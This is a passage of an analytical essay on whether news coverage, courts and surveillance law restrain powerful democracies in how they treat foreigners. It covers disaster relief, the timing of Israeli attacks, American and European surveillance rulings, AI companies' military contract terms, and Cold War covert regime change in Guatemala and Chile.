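It is hard to tell whether news coverage changes what a government does for foreigners, because the worst disasters attract both reporters and aid, and politicians who want to send help can alert the press themselves. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) quotes Jonathan Mermin's finding that influential politicians had spoken out about Somalia before television covered the crisis, although people often credit television with bringing about the American intervention there in 1992.

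They got round the problem by using the Olympic Games, which take up news time but don't affect how badly a flood or an earthquake hurts people. They also measured how much time the networks gave their top three stories each day. Their data covered about 5,000 natural disasters abroad between 1968 and 2002. The main American networks reported around 10 per cent of these on the evening news, and the American government's disaster office sent relief to about 20 per cent.

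Two storms in India illustrate the effect. The first killed 250 people when there was little other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released relief. About a year later, in May 1999, the second killed a reported 278 people on the day a student shot six classmates near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the American government gave the storm's victims nothing.

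Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. A disaster at the busiest time for news needed about six times as many as one at the quietest. For disasters that would make the news only on a quiet day, coverage raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. The average effect over all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, because many were certain to get relief or be refused it regardless of coverage.

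They also calculated how many people had to die in different regions for a disaster to have the same chance of appearing on the news, after adjusting for the type of disaster, the date and the number of people affected.

| Region | Share of disasters on the network news | Deaths needed to match one death in Europe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | 18% | 1 |
| South and Central America | 18% | 3 |
| Asia | 13% | 43 |
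| Africa | 4% | 45 |
| Pacific | 3% | 91 |

The kind of disaster mattered even more. To have the same chance of coverage as a volcano, a food shortage had to kill 38,920 times as many people. A famine abroad develops slowly and provides few dramatic pictures, so it is among the disasters least likely to appear on American television. This limits how far Amartya Sen's argument about famine and the free press applies across borders.

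More recent data suggest that the selectiveness extends beyond American television of the last century. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. They found that foreign coverage rose with the number of deaths but favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme heat or cold. The University of Bonn (2026) announced similar results about droughts and floods, from a European Commission database of 20,000 news sources.

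Disaster relief is an easy test of a government's responsiveness. The United States had not caused the disasters, and helping was cheap, since for most of the period an ambassador's declaration initially released no more than $25,000. Officials may have acted because citizens pressed them, because they wanted good publicity, or because they inferred from the coverage that the public cared. Eisensee and Strömberg cannot tell which. When a government has done the harm, publicity exposes it to blame, so it has a reason to avoid coverage.

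### Attacks on busy news days

*Attack When the World Is Not Watching?* (Durante and Zhuravskaya, 2018) suggests that Israel timed attacks on Palestinians to coincide with other major events in the American news. The study compares the dates of attacks between 2001 and 2011 with the dates of predictable events, such as elections, presidential inaugurations and major sports fixtures.

Zhuravskaya's summary of the research, *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines* (2017), reports that Israel carried out attacks on 53.2 per cent of days just before such an event and on 38.7 per cent of other days. The number of victims per day was also 1.51 times as high. The pattern appeared only for operations with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians. It did not appear for targeted killings, which the army considered too urgent to postpone, or for Palestinian attacks. All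 of these differences together would be hard to explain by chance or by some general rhythm of the conflict.

The timing of attacks followed the next day's news more closely than the same day's. Zhuravskaya explains that same-day and next-day reports were equally likely to give the number of victims, but next-day reports had more funerals, interviews with relatives and personal stories. In 2002, shortly before he became Israel's chief of staff, Moshe Ya'alon said that officers must consider how a photograph of a tank would look on CNN. He added that the army scheduled helicopter operations after dark because they were harder to photograph then.

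This fits poorly with the British experiment, in which photographs and personal stories made people uncomfortable without changing their view of whether a strike was justified. Israeli planners may have overestimated the effect of such coverage, or nightly coverage of funerals may affect the public in ways a single mock newspaper report cannot.

Israel's planners were worried about voters in another country because Israel relied on that country's government for arms and diplomatic support. Their efforts to avoid publicity are evidence that exposure can do damage, since they would otherwise have had little reason to avoid it. But their caution did little for Palestinians if it only moved an attack to another day. An AI hegemon would not depend on a patron in this way, so the only voters it would need to please would be its own.

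### From exposure to votes

The earlier condition for a leader's choice can combine the findings on exposure and concern. In the invented example, the leader gained 3 overall from an action that did 200 of harm abroad. If voters give foreigners a weight of 0.04, as the rough calculation from the British experiment suggests, they will stop the action only if their chance of learning about it is above 37.5 per cent. American networks covered about 10 per cent of foreign disasters, and 4 per cent of those in Africa. A war involving American troops would attract far more attention than a flood, but raids, sanctions and support for a client government might not.

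Concern about harm abroad punishes a leader at the polls only if it changes votes, and the experiments on civilian deaths measured only support for military action. Bush lost support over Abu Ghraib in the spring of 2004 but won re-election in November. *The Electoral Cost of War* (2007), by David Karol and Edward Miguel, compared states that had suffered more and fewer casualties and estimated that about 10,000 American dead and wounded in Iraq lost him nearly 2 per cent of the national vote. This method cannot detect a penalty for Iraqi deaths, because they can't be assigned to American states.

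Voters say they dislike openly selfish wars. In March 2026 YouGov (2026) asked 1,133 American adult citizens which goals justify military intervention abroad. Only 19 per cent said increasing access to oil always or usually does, while 51 per cent said it rarely or never does. For preventing terrorism, the figures were 47 and 19 per cent, so a president who wanted to intervene for oil would have good reason to present the intervention as a way to prevent terrorism.

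The link between concern and votes is therefore the weakest, at least on present evidence. Elected leaders may still hold back because they cannot be sure that voters will forgive them, and this fear could prevent harm without showing up in election results. But it gives them as much reason to hide an action as to abandon it, and hiding it is often easier. A covert operation protects leaders better than a busy news day does, because its planners intend voters never to learn who was responsible.

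## Do legal limits on state power protect people abroad?

Constitutional rights exist partly to protect people whom most voters dislike or have never heard of, so courts might protect people abroad even though elections apparently do not. But a court in the dominant country would first have to accept that foreigners have rights it can enforce, and American judges have mostly held that foreigners outside the country have no constitutional rights.

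### Where American constitutional rights stop

In 1986 Mexican police arrested René Verdugo-Urquidez, a Mexican citizen whom American officials suspected of leading a drug-smuggling organization, and handed him to US marshals at the border. American drug agents then searched his two homes in Mexico with the approval of the Mexican police but without an American warrant. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the search did not violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects "the people" against unreasonable searches. Chief Justice Rehnquist took "the people" to mean those who belong to the national community or have a substantial connection with it. He wrote that any protection for foreigners abroad from such searches would have to come from diplomacy, a treaty or legislation.

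Justice Brennan argued in dissent that the US government had to obey its own constitution when it investigated Verdugo-Urquidez in Mexico, because it had applied its criminal law to him there.

The main exception concerns Guantánamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba. Bosnian police arrested Lakhdar Boumediene, an Algerian-born citizen of Bosnia, in 2001, and the United States held him at the base from January 2002. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Court ruled by five votes to four that foreign prisoners there could ask a federal judge to review their detention, and struck down a law that had tried to prevent this. Cuba was formally sovereign over the base, but the United States had complete control. Justice Kennedy wrote that the government could not switch the constitution on or off by choosing where to hold people. A judge ordered Boumediene's release that November, after almost seven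 years there. In 2010 an appeals court refused the same right to prisoners at Bagram in Afghanistan, where the United States had less control and a war was going on.

*Hernández v. Mesa* (2020) arose after a Border Patrol agent in Texas shot across the border in 2010 and killed Sergio Hernández, a 15-year-old Mexican. His parents said he had been playing with friends, while the agent said he had been throwing rocks. American prosecutors brought no charges, and the United States refused to extradite the agent to Mexico. The Court ruled, again by five to four, that the parents could not sue him for damages. The majority reasoned that Congress had not authorized such a suit and that judges should not create one where foreign relations and border security were at stake. The Court did not decide whether the constitution had protected Hernández.

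In 2020 the Court also decided *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society*. Congress had required organizations that received money from PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court had ruled in 2013 that imposing this on American organizations violated their freedom of speech, but it now allowed the government to impose it on their foreign affiliates. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the constitution, with possible exceptions in places under American control, and that the affiliates were legally separate from their American partners. Justice Breyer wrote in dissent that the Court had never before adopted so absolute a rule.

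The Guantánamo exception depends on physical control, so it would do little to protect people from a hegemon that rarely needed to detain anyone. People it watched, bombed or put under economic pressure from a distance would be in a position closer to that of Verdugo-Urquidez or Hernández.

### Whom Section 702 protects

Rehnquist left the protection of foreigners to the elected branches. Under the original 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the government generally has to persuade a special court that there is probable cause to believe a target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2008, Congress added Section 702 to cover surveillance of people the government reasonably believes to be foreigners outside the United States.

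According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification to the FISA court, with procedures for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching what the intelligence agencies collect. If the judges approve it, the agencies can choose their own targets for up to a year, without a judge reviewing each one, and compel American communications companies to help.

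The agency only has to expect a target to have or exchange foreign intelligence, so the target need not be a spy, a terrorist or a criminal suspect. The legal definition of foreign intelligence includes information about American foreign affairs, so a Danish official negotiating a trade agreement could in principle be a target. Since 2024 the definition has also covered the international trade in drugs that cause overdose deaths, and the court approved a certification for that purpose in 2025.

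The law gives more protection to US persons, chiefly citizens and lawful permanent residents. To target a US person, even one living abroad, the government needs an individual court order based on probable cause. It also may not target a foreigner as a pretext for reading the messages of someone in the United States. The government still collects messages that Americans send to a target, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search the collected messages for information about Americans without a warrant. The court must ensure that the rules for these searches satisfy the Fourth Amendment, but after *Verdugo-Urquidez* that amendment does not protect a foreigner abroad.

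*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that FBI searches for Americans' information fell by about 94 per cent, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. But the estimated number of foreign targets rose over the same period from about 246,000 to 349,823. It rose by a fifth in 2025 alone, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2026).

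The drop in searches followed years of scandal over searches for protesters, political donors and members of Congress, and a 2024 law that tightened the FBI's rules. It looks like a result of the government's accountability to Americans. But the drop may be smaller than it appears. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an advocacy piece, says that the FISA court criticized the government in an unpublished ruling for using filters to find Americans' messages without logging these as searches. The rise in foreign targets also doesn't prove that agencies became careless, since ODNI attributes such changes partly to world events and new priorities.

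### The lapse of 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on a renewal. In April the House had voted 235 to 191 to extend it for three years. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the bill would have required monthly reviews of every FBI search for a US person, required FBI attorneys to approve those searches, and added criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill.

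The House rejected a last attempt at a temporary extension by 198 to 218. According to the Associated Press's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), Democrats refused to support an extension because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a loyalist with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. They worried about what he might do to Americans.

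Collection continued anyway because the court had reportedly approved a one-year certification in March, and the law keeps such approvals in force until they expire. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the end date as 17 March 2027. In November Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. It was less clear whether agencies could add new foreign targets under the old approval, a question Defense One (2026) raised in June.

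Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew Section 702 before the new Congress met in January 2027, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. More than two dozen civil liberties groups opposed that plan. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* quotes their letter, which demanded that the government get a warrant before reading "the private communications of US persons" in the Section 702 databases. Congress had still not settled the defence bill in early December, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026).

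A warrant rule of this kind would not give people abroad any more protection, as the anoni.net community points out. They might gain more if Congress did nothing. Once the last approval ran out, the government would generally need an individual court order, based on probable cause, for each target it now reaches under Section 702. It could not meet that standard for many foreigners it can lawfully target today. This protection would result from a dispute over Americans' privacy, and it might not last. In June two senior Republican senators urged the administration to find other ways to monitor the same targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. The agencies can also collect messages outside the United States under an older presidential order, without going to the FISA court.

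### A right to complain from Europe

Some foreigners can challenge American surveillance because European court rulings pushed the United States to let them. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) describes how the European Union's highest court struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, the second in 2020. Both cases grew out of complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. The judges found that American surveillance did not meet European privacy standards and that Europeans had no adequate remedy.

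American companies needed the data, and in October 2022 President Biden issued Executive Order 14086. It lets agencies collect communications only as far as necessary and proportionate for an approved intelligence purpose, whatever the person's nationality. It also forbids spying to suppress dissent or to disadvantage people for their ethnicity or religion.

The order created a two-stage complaints procedure. Someone in Europe complains to a national data protection authority, which passes the case to the civil liberties officer of the American intelligence community. If that officer's answer doesn't satisfy the complainant, a new Data Protection Review Court can look at the secret evidence, hear a special advocate for the complainant's interests, and order the agencies to delete data or stop collecting it. The complainant doesn't have to prove that the agencies intercepted their data, but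 is told only that the court either found no violation or ordered a suitable remedy, without learning which.

This comes closer to Grant and Keohane's definition of accountability than anything else in American surveillance law. The agencies must meet standards, and judges can decide whether they did and order a remedy. But only people from countries that the attorney general has approved can complain. The conditions for approval include that the country protects Americans' data and that approving it would serve American interests. Danes can complain, but North Koreans and Iraqis cannot. The review court is also part of the executive branch, and a later president could revoke the order that created it.

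The scheme has survived one challenge. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the current data arrangement, partly because he thought the review court was not independent. The judges rejected his case on 3 September 2025. They assessed the arrangement as it stood when the EU adopted it in 2023, so President Trump's removal of three members of an American privacy oversight board in January 2025 did not help Latombe's case. The board was supposed to review how the complaints procedure worked, and the removals left it without a quorum. In *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, Nash (2025) called the arrangement politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025).

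Europeans obtained this remedy because their courts could interrupt a profitable flow of data. That threat is part of R, the cost that outsiders can impose, in the earlier condition for a leader's choice. A hegemon strong enough to ignore economic pressure would have less reason to keep the remedy.

### Courts that bind the state abroad

European judges have also limited what their own governments may do to foreigners. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, used to collect communications between foreigners abroad under a law that did not treat them as having German constitutional rights. Reporters Without Borders and several journalists, most of them working outside Germany, challenged this law, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled for them in May 2020.

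The German court asked whose power the constitution was meant to restrain, whereas Rehnquist had asked who belonged to "the people". Germany's constitution says that basic rights bind the legislature, the executive and the courts, and it does not confine that duty to German territory. The court therefore held that foreigners abroad could rely on the privacy of telecommunications and the freedom of the press as defences against German surveillance.

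The court accepted foreign surveillance as legitimate in principle but required a specified purpose, limits on bulk collection, special protection for journalists and lawyers, and independent supervision with powers like a court's. Parliament passed a new law, and an independent control council began supervising the BND in 2022. Most people whose messages the BND intercepts will never know, so they still depend on others to act for them, as a press freedom organization did in this case.

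The European Court of Human Rights reached a narrower result in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023). Joshua Wieder lived in Florida and Claudio Guarnieri in Berlin. They believed that British agencies had intercepted their communications, but a British tribunal had refused to examine their complaints because the men were outside the United Kingdom. The court held that the interference with the men's privacy took place in Britain, where British officials intercepted, searched and used the messages. The European Convention on Human Rights therefore protected both men, and the British government had violated their right to privacy.

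If American courts followed this reasoning, foreigners would have a strong claim against surveillance under Section 702, since American companies hand over the messages inside the United States. The same would be true if an AI system analysed foreigners' data in an American datacentre. But the United States is not a party to the Convention, and the judgment doesn't settle what would happen if an agency did all its work abroad.

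These rulings show that a democracy can give foreigners enforceable rights without crippling its intelligence services, but they do not show that the most likely hegemon would accept such rights.

### The law of war

The law of armed conflict gives civilians the same protection whatever their nationality. Soldiers may not deliberately target civilians, must take precautions to spare them, and may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. But these rules apply only in armed conflict, so they don't limit surveillance or trade pressure in peacetime, and they permit many civilian deaths if the military target is important enough.

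When a state attacks people abroad, its own government is usually the main enforcer of the legal limits on that attack. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military defended the strike, then admitted the mistake after journalists investigated, but disciplined nobody. That decision may have been legally correct, since an honest mistake is not necessarily a war crime, but the bereaved families had no independent court in which to challenge it.

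Relatives of two Yemeni men killed in a 2012 American drone strike sued in both the United States and Germany. An American appeals court dismissed their suit in 2017, holding that judges could not second-guess the executive's decision to strike. One of its judges agreed that precedent required this, but she called congressional oversight a joke and asked who else would provide a check. The German suit concerned the American base at Ramstein, which relays signals for drone operations. In July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad from another state's violations of international law. It still rejected the complaint, partly because it found insufficient evidence that the United States was systematically violating that law.

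International bodies that might enforce legal limits on a powerful state depend on its cooperation, or at least on its not punishing them. The International Criminal Court can try individuals when their own country will not. The United States has never joined the court, but Afghanistan has, and in 2020 the court's judges authorized an investigation there that included alleged torture by American forces and the CIA. The Trump administration imposed sanctions on the prosecutor. Her successor gave the American part of the investigation low priority in 2021, citing limited resources. Trump imposed new sanctions on the court's officials in 2025. The UN Security Council can also act against violations, but the United States can veto such action.

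### The same line in rules for AI

In his January essay, Amodei based his red line against domestic mass surveillance on the general principle that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. This principle concerns the effect on the democracy itself, so it could permit surveillance of a foreign population that leaves the democracy's own institutions intact, even if the people watched had done nothing wrong.

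Within weeks this distinction became part of a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. In a statement on 26 February 2026, Amodei refused to give up two restrictions, on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. He wrote that the company supported AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was illegal, or in weapons without human involvement. It then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

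Amodei gave different reasons for the two restrictions. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because current AI was too unreliable, and added that such weapons might eventually become critical to national defence. The restriction on autonomous weapons protected foreigners as well as Americans, but his reason for it would no longer apply once the systems became reliable enough.

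OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department at the height of the dispute. Its published list of prohibited uses included mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. After critics said the wording was too weak, OpenAI announced an amendment in early March stating that the department would not intentionally use the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including through commercially purchased data. For intelligence work, the published terms required compliance with existing law and a defined foreign intelligence purpose. Foreigners received no equivalent promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the service without a further change to the contract, which gave foreigners some indirect protection.

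The weapons clause also applied regardless of the target's nationality. It barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. But the department writes that policy and can change it.

Both companies were negotiating over what to forbid beyond existing law, and they used their bargaining power to protect Americans. Under a contract that otherwise permits every lawful use, foreigners have only the protections the law gives them, which are limited under Section 702 and *Verdugo-Urquidez*.

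In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes turning some of these limits into law. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police. He accepts a case for using them against foreign adversaries, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but sees "no justification for their use against Americans". He would also stop the government from buying data Americans have shared with private companies and analysing it in bulk.

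He also proposes that autonomous weapons be required to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human officers, perhaps through an off switch held by judges or a legal panel. A judge could then stop an unlawful attack on people abroad, provided that the law gave foreigners some protection and someone could bring the case in time.

Amodei says that most of his recommendations are relevant outside the United States, and he wants every member of a coalition of democracies to adopt similar safeguards. These would protect French citizens from the French state, for example, but a government's promise to restrain itself at home would not prevent it from watching another member's population. People outside the coalition would have even less protection.

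### Is the distinction justified?

Defenders of the distinction usually argue that a state has powers over people at home that it lacks over people abroad. It can arrest, tax and prosecute its citizens, and a government that reads their messages can use what it learns to crush the opposition. A French government that reads a Canadian's email cannot normally send police to her door. Domestic surveillance also threatens the voters, journalists and judges who can correct a government's mistakes. If a democracy could restrain its use of AI only at home or only abroad, restraint at home would probably do more even for foreigners in the long run, because it would protect the citizens most able to object on their behalf.

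Foreign intelligence also serves defence. A government usually cannot ask a hostile state's police to search a terrorist's house, and a warrant rule written for domestic crime would be poorly suited to detecting an invasion before it starts. American officials credit Section 702 with helping to disrupt terrorist plots and providing insight into ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure, according to the Associated Press. Some of this intelligence also benefits people in allied countries.

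The argument about police powers is sound for most countries but weaker for a very powerful one. Officials also say that Section 702 contributed to the killing of Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's leader, in a drone strike in 2022, so surveillance abroad can have consequences more severe than arrest. The United States can also freeze a foreigner's assets, refuse a visa or seek extradition. A hegemon with cheap drones and AI analysts could have as much practical power over a person abroad as many governments have over their own citizens, and Brennan's argument in *Verdugo-Urquidez* would then apply to far more people than drug suspects.

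The argument from defence justifies spying on foreigners for a good reason, but it does not justify denying them an independent judge to check that reason. Germany has required such supervision since 2022, and its foreign intelligence service continues to operate. But Germany relies heavily on American intelligence, so the same rules may be a greater burden for a country that gathers most of its own.

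## How did elected governments treat other countries during the Cold War?

Voters, reporters and judges can restrain a government only if they find out what it is doing. Between 1947 and 1989, American presidents tried to replace dozens of foreign governments, mostly through covert action, meaning operations designed so that the government behind them could deny its role. Britain and France ran such operations too, but they have released much less about them, so nearly all the systematic evidence is American.

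### How often it happened

In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counts 64 covert and 6 overt American attempts to replace another country's leaders or political system. The covert attempts include assassination plots, coups, arms for rebels and secret help for a party in an election. O'Rourke used declassified records and counted a case only if at least three original documents supported it.

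Her rules keep the count fairly low. She treats a campaign against one government as a single case, so three coups that the United States encouraged in quick succession in Guatemala count once. She leaves out secret aid that kept allied rulers, such as the Saudi royal family, in power. She also leaves out the Greek coup of 1967 and the Argentine coup of 1976 because she found no active American role in planning or carrying them out. But she includes five cases in which the United States secretly helped a governing party win elections, which others might call propping up an ally.

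The side the United States backed took power in 25 (39 per cent) of the covert attempts and about two-thirds of the overt ones. Support for armed dissidents overthrew only 4 of 35 governments, while 9 of 13 coup attempts succeeded. Parties with secret American help won about three-quarters of their elections, though many were already ahead in the polls.

In 44 of the 64 covert cases, the United States supported authoritarian forces, and at least six of these operations aimed to replace a liberal democracy. This roughly fits the earlier theory that elected leaders prefer client autocrats. But in eight covert cases and three overt ones, the United States promoted democracy in an authoritarian state. O'Rourke thinks American officials were pragmatic, favouring elections where they believed most people shared their aims and a junta or dictator where they believed only a minority did.

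Eighteen of the covert targets, or 28 per cent, were democracies. Democracies made up 34 per cent of the countries that the United States could have targeted, weighted by how long each existed. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so having an elected government gave a country little detectable protection.

Interference in elections was more common. Levin (2016), in *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers*, found 117 cases between 1946 and 2000, of which 81 were American and 36 Soviet or Russian. They affected about one in nine of the period's competitive national elections. Levin counted an act only if the foreign government meant to help or hurt one side and spent or risked something significant to do so. Secret campaign money and public threats to cut off aid count, but a photograph with a favoured candidate does not. Voters in the target country did not know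 of 64 per cent of the interventions before election day.

The dataset covers only two interveners, because most other states' archives are closed. The Soviet figures depend heavily on notes that a KGB archivist, Vasili Mitrokhin, smuggled to the West. The figures also understate Soviet control over other countries, because those without competitive elections could not appear in the data. A revised version, which Levin (2025) describes in *Introducing PEIG 2.0*, has 37 per cent more cases, partly because it runs to 2014 and partly because a new search found cases the first version missed.

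### Guatemala, 1954

Jacobo Arbenz won Guatemala's presidential election in 1950. His land reform gave plots to about 100,000 peasant families and took hundreds of thousands of uncultivated acres from the United Fruit Company, an American banana grower. The government offered to pay the value the company had declared for tax, which was far less than the company now said the land was worth. Arbenz had Communist friends and advisers, although their party held only four seats in the Guatemalan Congress.

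President Truman approved a plot against Arbenz in 1952, but his officials called it off after it leaked. President Eisenhower authorized a second one in 1953. The CIA armed a few hundred exiles under a former colonel, Carlos Castillo Armas, supplied aircraft to bomb Guatemalan targets, and ran a radio station that exaggerated the rebels' strength. The exiles crossed the border on 18 June 1954 and made little progress. But the army's officers feared that the United States would invade if they defeated Castillo Armas, so they abandoned Arbenz, who resigned on 27 June.

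American officials publicly described this as an uprising by Guatemalans. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, had persuaded the publisher of *The New York Times* to keep Sydney Gruson, a reporter Dulles distrusted, out of Guatemala. Congress never voted on the operation, but it might well have approved it, since the Senate voted 69 to 1 in the last week of June for a resolution condemning Soviet interference in the hemisphere. Eisenhower probably had more to fear from Latin American governments than from Congress, because the United States had signed a charter promising not to intervene in their affairs.

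United Fruit lobbied hard against Arbenz, and many writers have blamed the coup on the company. O'Rourke doubts this. Richard Bissell, a CIA official who helped plan the operation, said that the company had drawn Washington's attention to Guatemala but had not influenced the decision to act. The Guatemalan Communist leader José Manuel Fortuny agreed that "they would have overthrown us even if we had grown no bananas".

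Castillo Armas reversed most of the land reform and took the vote away from people who could not read, which excluded most of the electorate. A palace guard shot him dead in 1957. A civil war began in 1960 and lasted until 1996. The peace agreement set up a truth commission, which estimated that more than 200,000 people had died or disappeared and attributed 93 per cent of the violations it documented to the state and its paramilitary allies.

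The coup did not make this war inevitable. Guatemalan officers and landowners made their own decisions over four decades, though with American weapons and training for much of that time. O'Rourke's statistics suggest that the violence was part of a wider pattern. She compared countries the United States had targeted for regime change with similar countries it had not. The targeted countries were more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing later, especially if their governments survived the attempt, as Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021) note in *Roundtable 13-3*, a set of reviews of her book. Such a comparison can adjust only for differences that researchers can measure, and the United States may have chosen countries already closer to collapse.

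### Chile, 1970 to 1973

Chile had elected its governments since 1932. In its 1964 election, the CIA secretly paid more than half the costs of the Christian Democrat Eduardo Frei's campaign. According to Levin, the American help also seems to have included smuggling frozen meat into the country to relieve a shortage before the vote.

In 1970 the Socialist Salvador Allende looked likely to do well in Chile's presidential election. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, said the issues were "much too important for the Chilean voters to be left to decide for themselves". Allende came first on 4 September with 36 per cent of the vote. Since no candidate had a majority, the Chilean Congress had to choose the president in October.

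On 15 September Nixon ordered the CIA's director, Richard Helms, to prevent Allende from taking office. Helms's handwritten notes include the phrase "make the economy scream". Nixon also told him to keep the plan from the State Department, the Defense Department and the American ambassador in Chile. The main obstacle to a coup was General René Schneider, the army's commander, who insisted that soldiers obey the constitution. The CIA encouraged officers who wanted to kidnap him and gave one group submachine guns. On 22 October another group, which had also been in contact with the CIA, shot Schneider while trying to kidnap him, and he died three days later. His killing rallied Chileans behind the constitution, and their Congress confirmed Allende.

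Over the next three years the CIA spent about $8 million on Allende's opponents, including the newspaper *El Mercurio*, and the United States restricted loans to Chile. The armed forces overthrew him on 11 September 1973. A US Senate investigation later found no evidence that Americans had taken a direct part in that coup. Allende's government had also caused some of its own problems, including very high inflation and shortages, and most of Chile's Congress opposed him. American pressure made his position worse, but nobody can say with confidence that he would have stayed in power without it.

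General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship lasted until 1990. Official Chilean commissions have recognized more than 3,000 people it killed or forcibly disappeared, and about 38,000 who survived political imprisonment and torture.

American voters knew almost nothing of this when they re-elected Nixon by a landslide in November 1972. In March of that year, the columnist Jack Anderson had published papers showing that ITT, a telephone company with large investments in Chile, had discussed with the CIA how to stop Allende. Senators investigated, but in 1973 Helms told them that the CIA had not tried to overthrow Chile's government. He later pleaded no contest to failing to testify fully, and in 1977 a judge gave him a suspended sentence and a $2,000 fine. He was punished for misleading the senators, not for anything he had done to Chileans.

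### Who gained

Two economic studies examine who benefited from such operations. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) examines the share prices of multinational companies that had lost property to a foreign government and stood to recover it if an American-backed coup succeeded. It measures each share's abnormal return, which is the difference between its actual return and the return predicted from movements in the wider market.

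The shares rose after officials secretly authorized a coup, before the public could have known about it. For a company that had lost all its property to nationalization, the average abnormal return was 9 per cent over four days and more than 13 per cent over sixteen. The secret authorizations accounted for more of the total rise than the coups did. The most likely explanation is that someone with inside knowledge traded on it or passed it on. If so, some investors learned about their government's plans well before voters did. But the evidence comes from only a few coups, and public signs of worsening relations with those governments could also have moved prices.

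Berger, Easterly and colleagues (2013) found in *Commercial Imperialism* that after the CIA intervened in a country, its imports from the United States increased dramatically while its exports to the United States did not change. The extra imports were mainly in industries where American producers had a comparative disadvantage, so other countries could supply the goods relatively more cheaply. A country free to choose would not normally buy more of these goods from the United States. Lower trade costs, a change of ideology and American loans did not explain the increase, and in a 2010 working paper Berger and colleagues traced it to direct purchases by the foreign governments. It looks as if rulers who depended on American support were repaying the United States with public money.

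O'Rourke found no significant change in the target countries' total trade with the United States. She also cites Paul Zachary, Kathleen Deloughery and Alexander Downes, who found that trade fell by 37.5 per cent after successful American regime changes in Latin America since 1816. Berger and colleagues measured something different, because they included operations that propped up existing leaders. Such leaders may have been better placed to return favours than a new government in a country recovering from a coup.

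Evidence that companies profited does not show that presidents acted to help them. O'Rourke points out that most targets in Eastern Europe, Africa and Asia had little American investment, and that the United States tolerated large expropriations in Mexico and Peru. In a taped conversation shortly after the Chilean coup, Kissinger told Nixon that they had never done anything for ITT. But a company's gains can matter politically even if the president wasn't acting on its behalf, because the people who profited from an operation had no reason to expose it.

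### Secret attacks on elected governments

Political scientists have found that democracies rarely fight each other, a pattern they call the democratic peace. One explanation is that leaders who face elections avoid wars that voters would resent. Another is that democracies respect one another's right to self-government. Both explanations make it puzzling that the United States secretly attacked elected governments.

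David Forsythe, in *Democracy, War, and Covert Action* (1992), and Bruce Russett, in *Grasping the Democratic Peace* (1993), argue that the targets were not secure democracies. Guatemala had held competitive elections for only about a decade. Chile is harder to explain this way. Levin also found that 38 per cent of American and Soviet election interventions were in countries with the highest democracy score, though most involved money or propaganda rather than force. Defenders of the democratic peace can still say that covert violence against a mature democracy was rare.

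Michael Poznansky argues in *Stasis or Decay?* (2015) that American leaders stopped treating a country as a fellow democracy when they thought its democracy would not last. Some of them sincerely believed that Chile's Marxist president would abolish elections, and that overthrowing him would save Chilean democracy in the long run. O'Rourke replies that many of the left-wing parties had repeatedly committed themselves to democratic rules, and that American officials sometimes admitted this. She suspects that officials adjusted their idea of democracy to suit their strategy.

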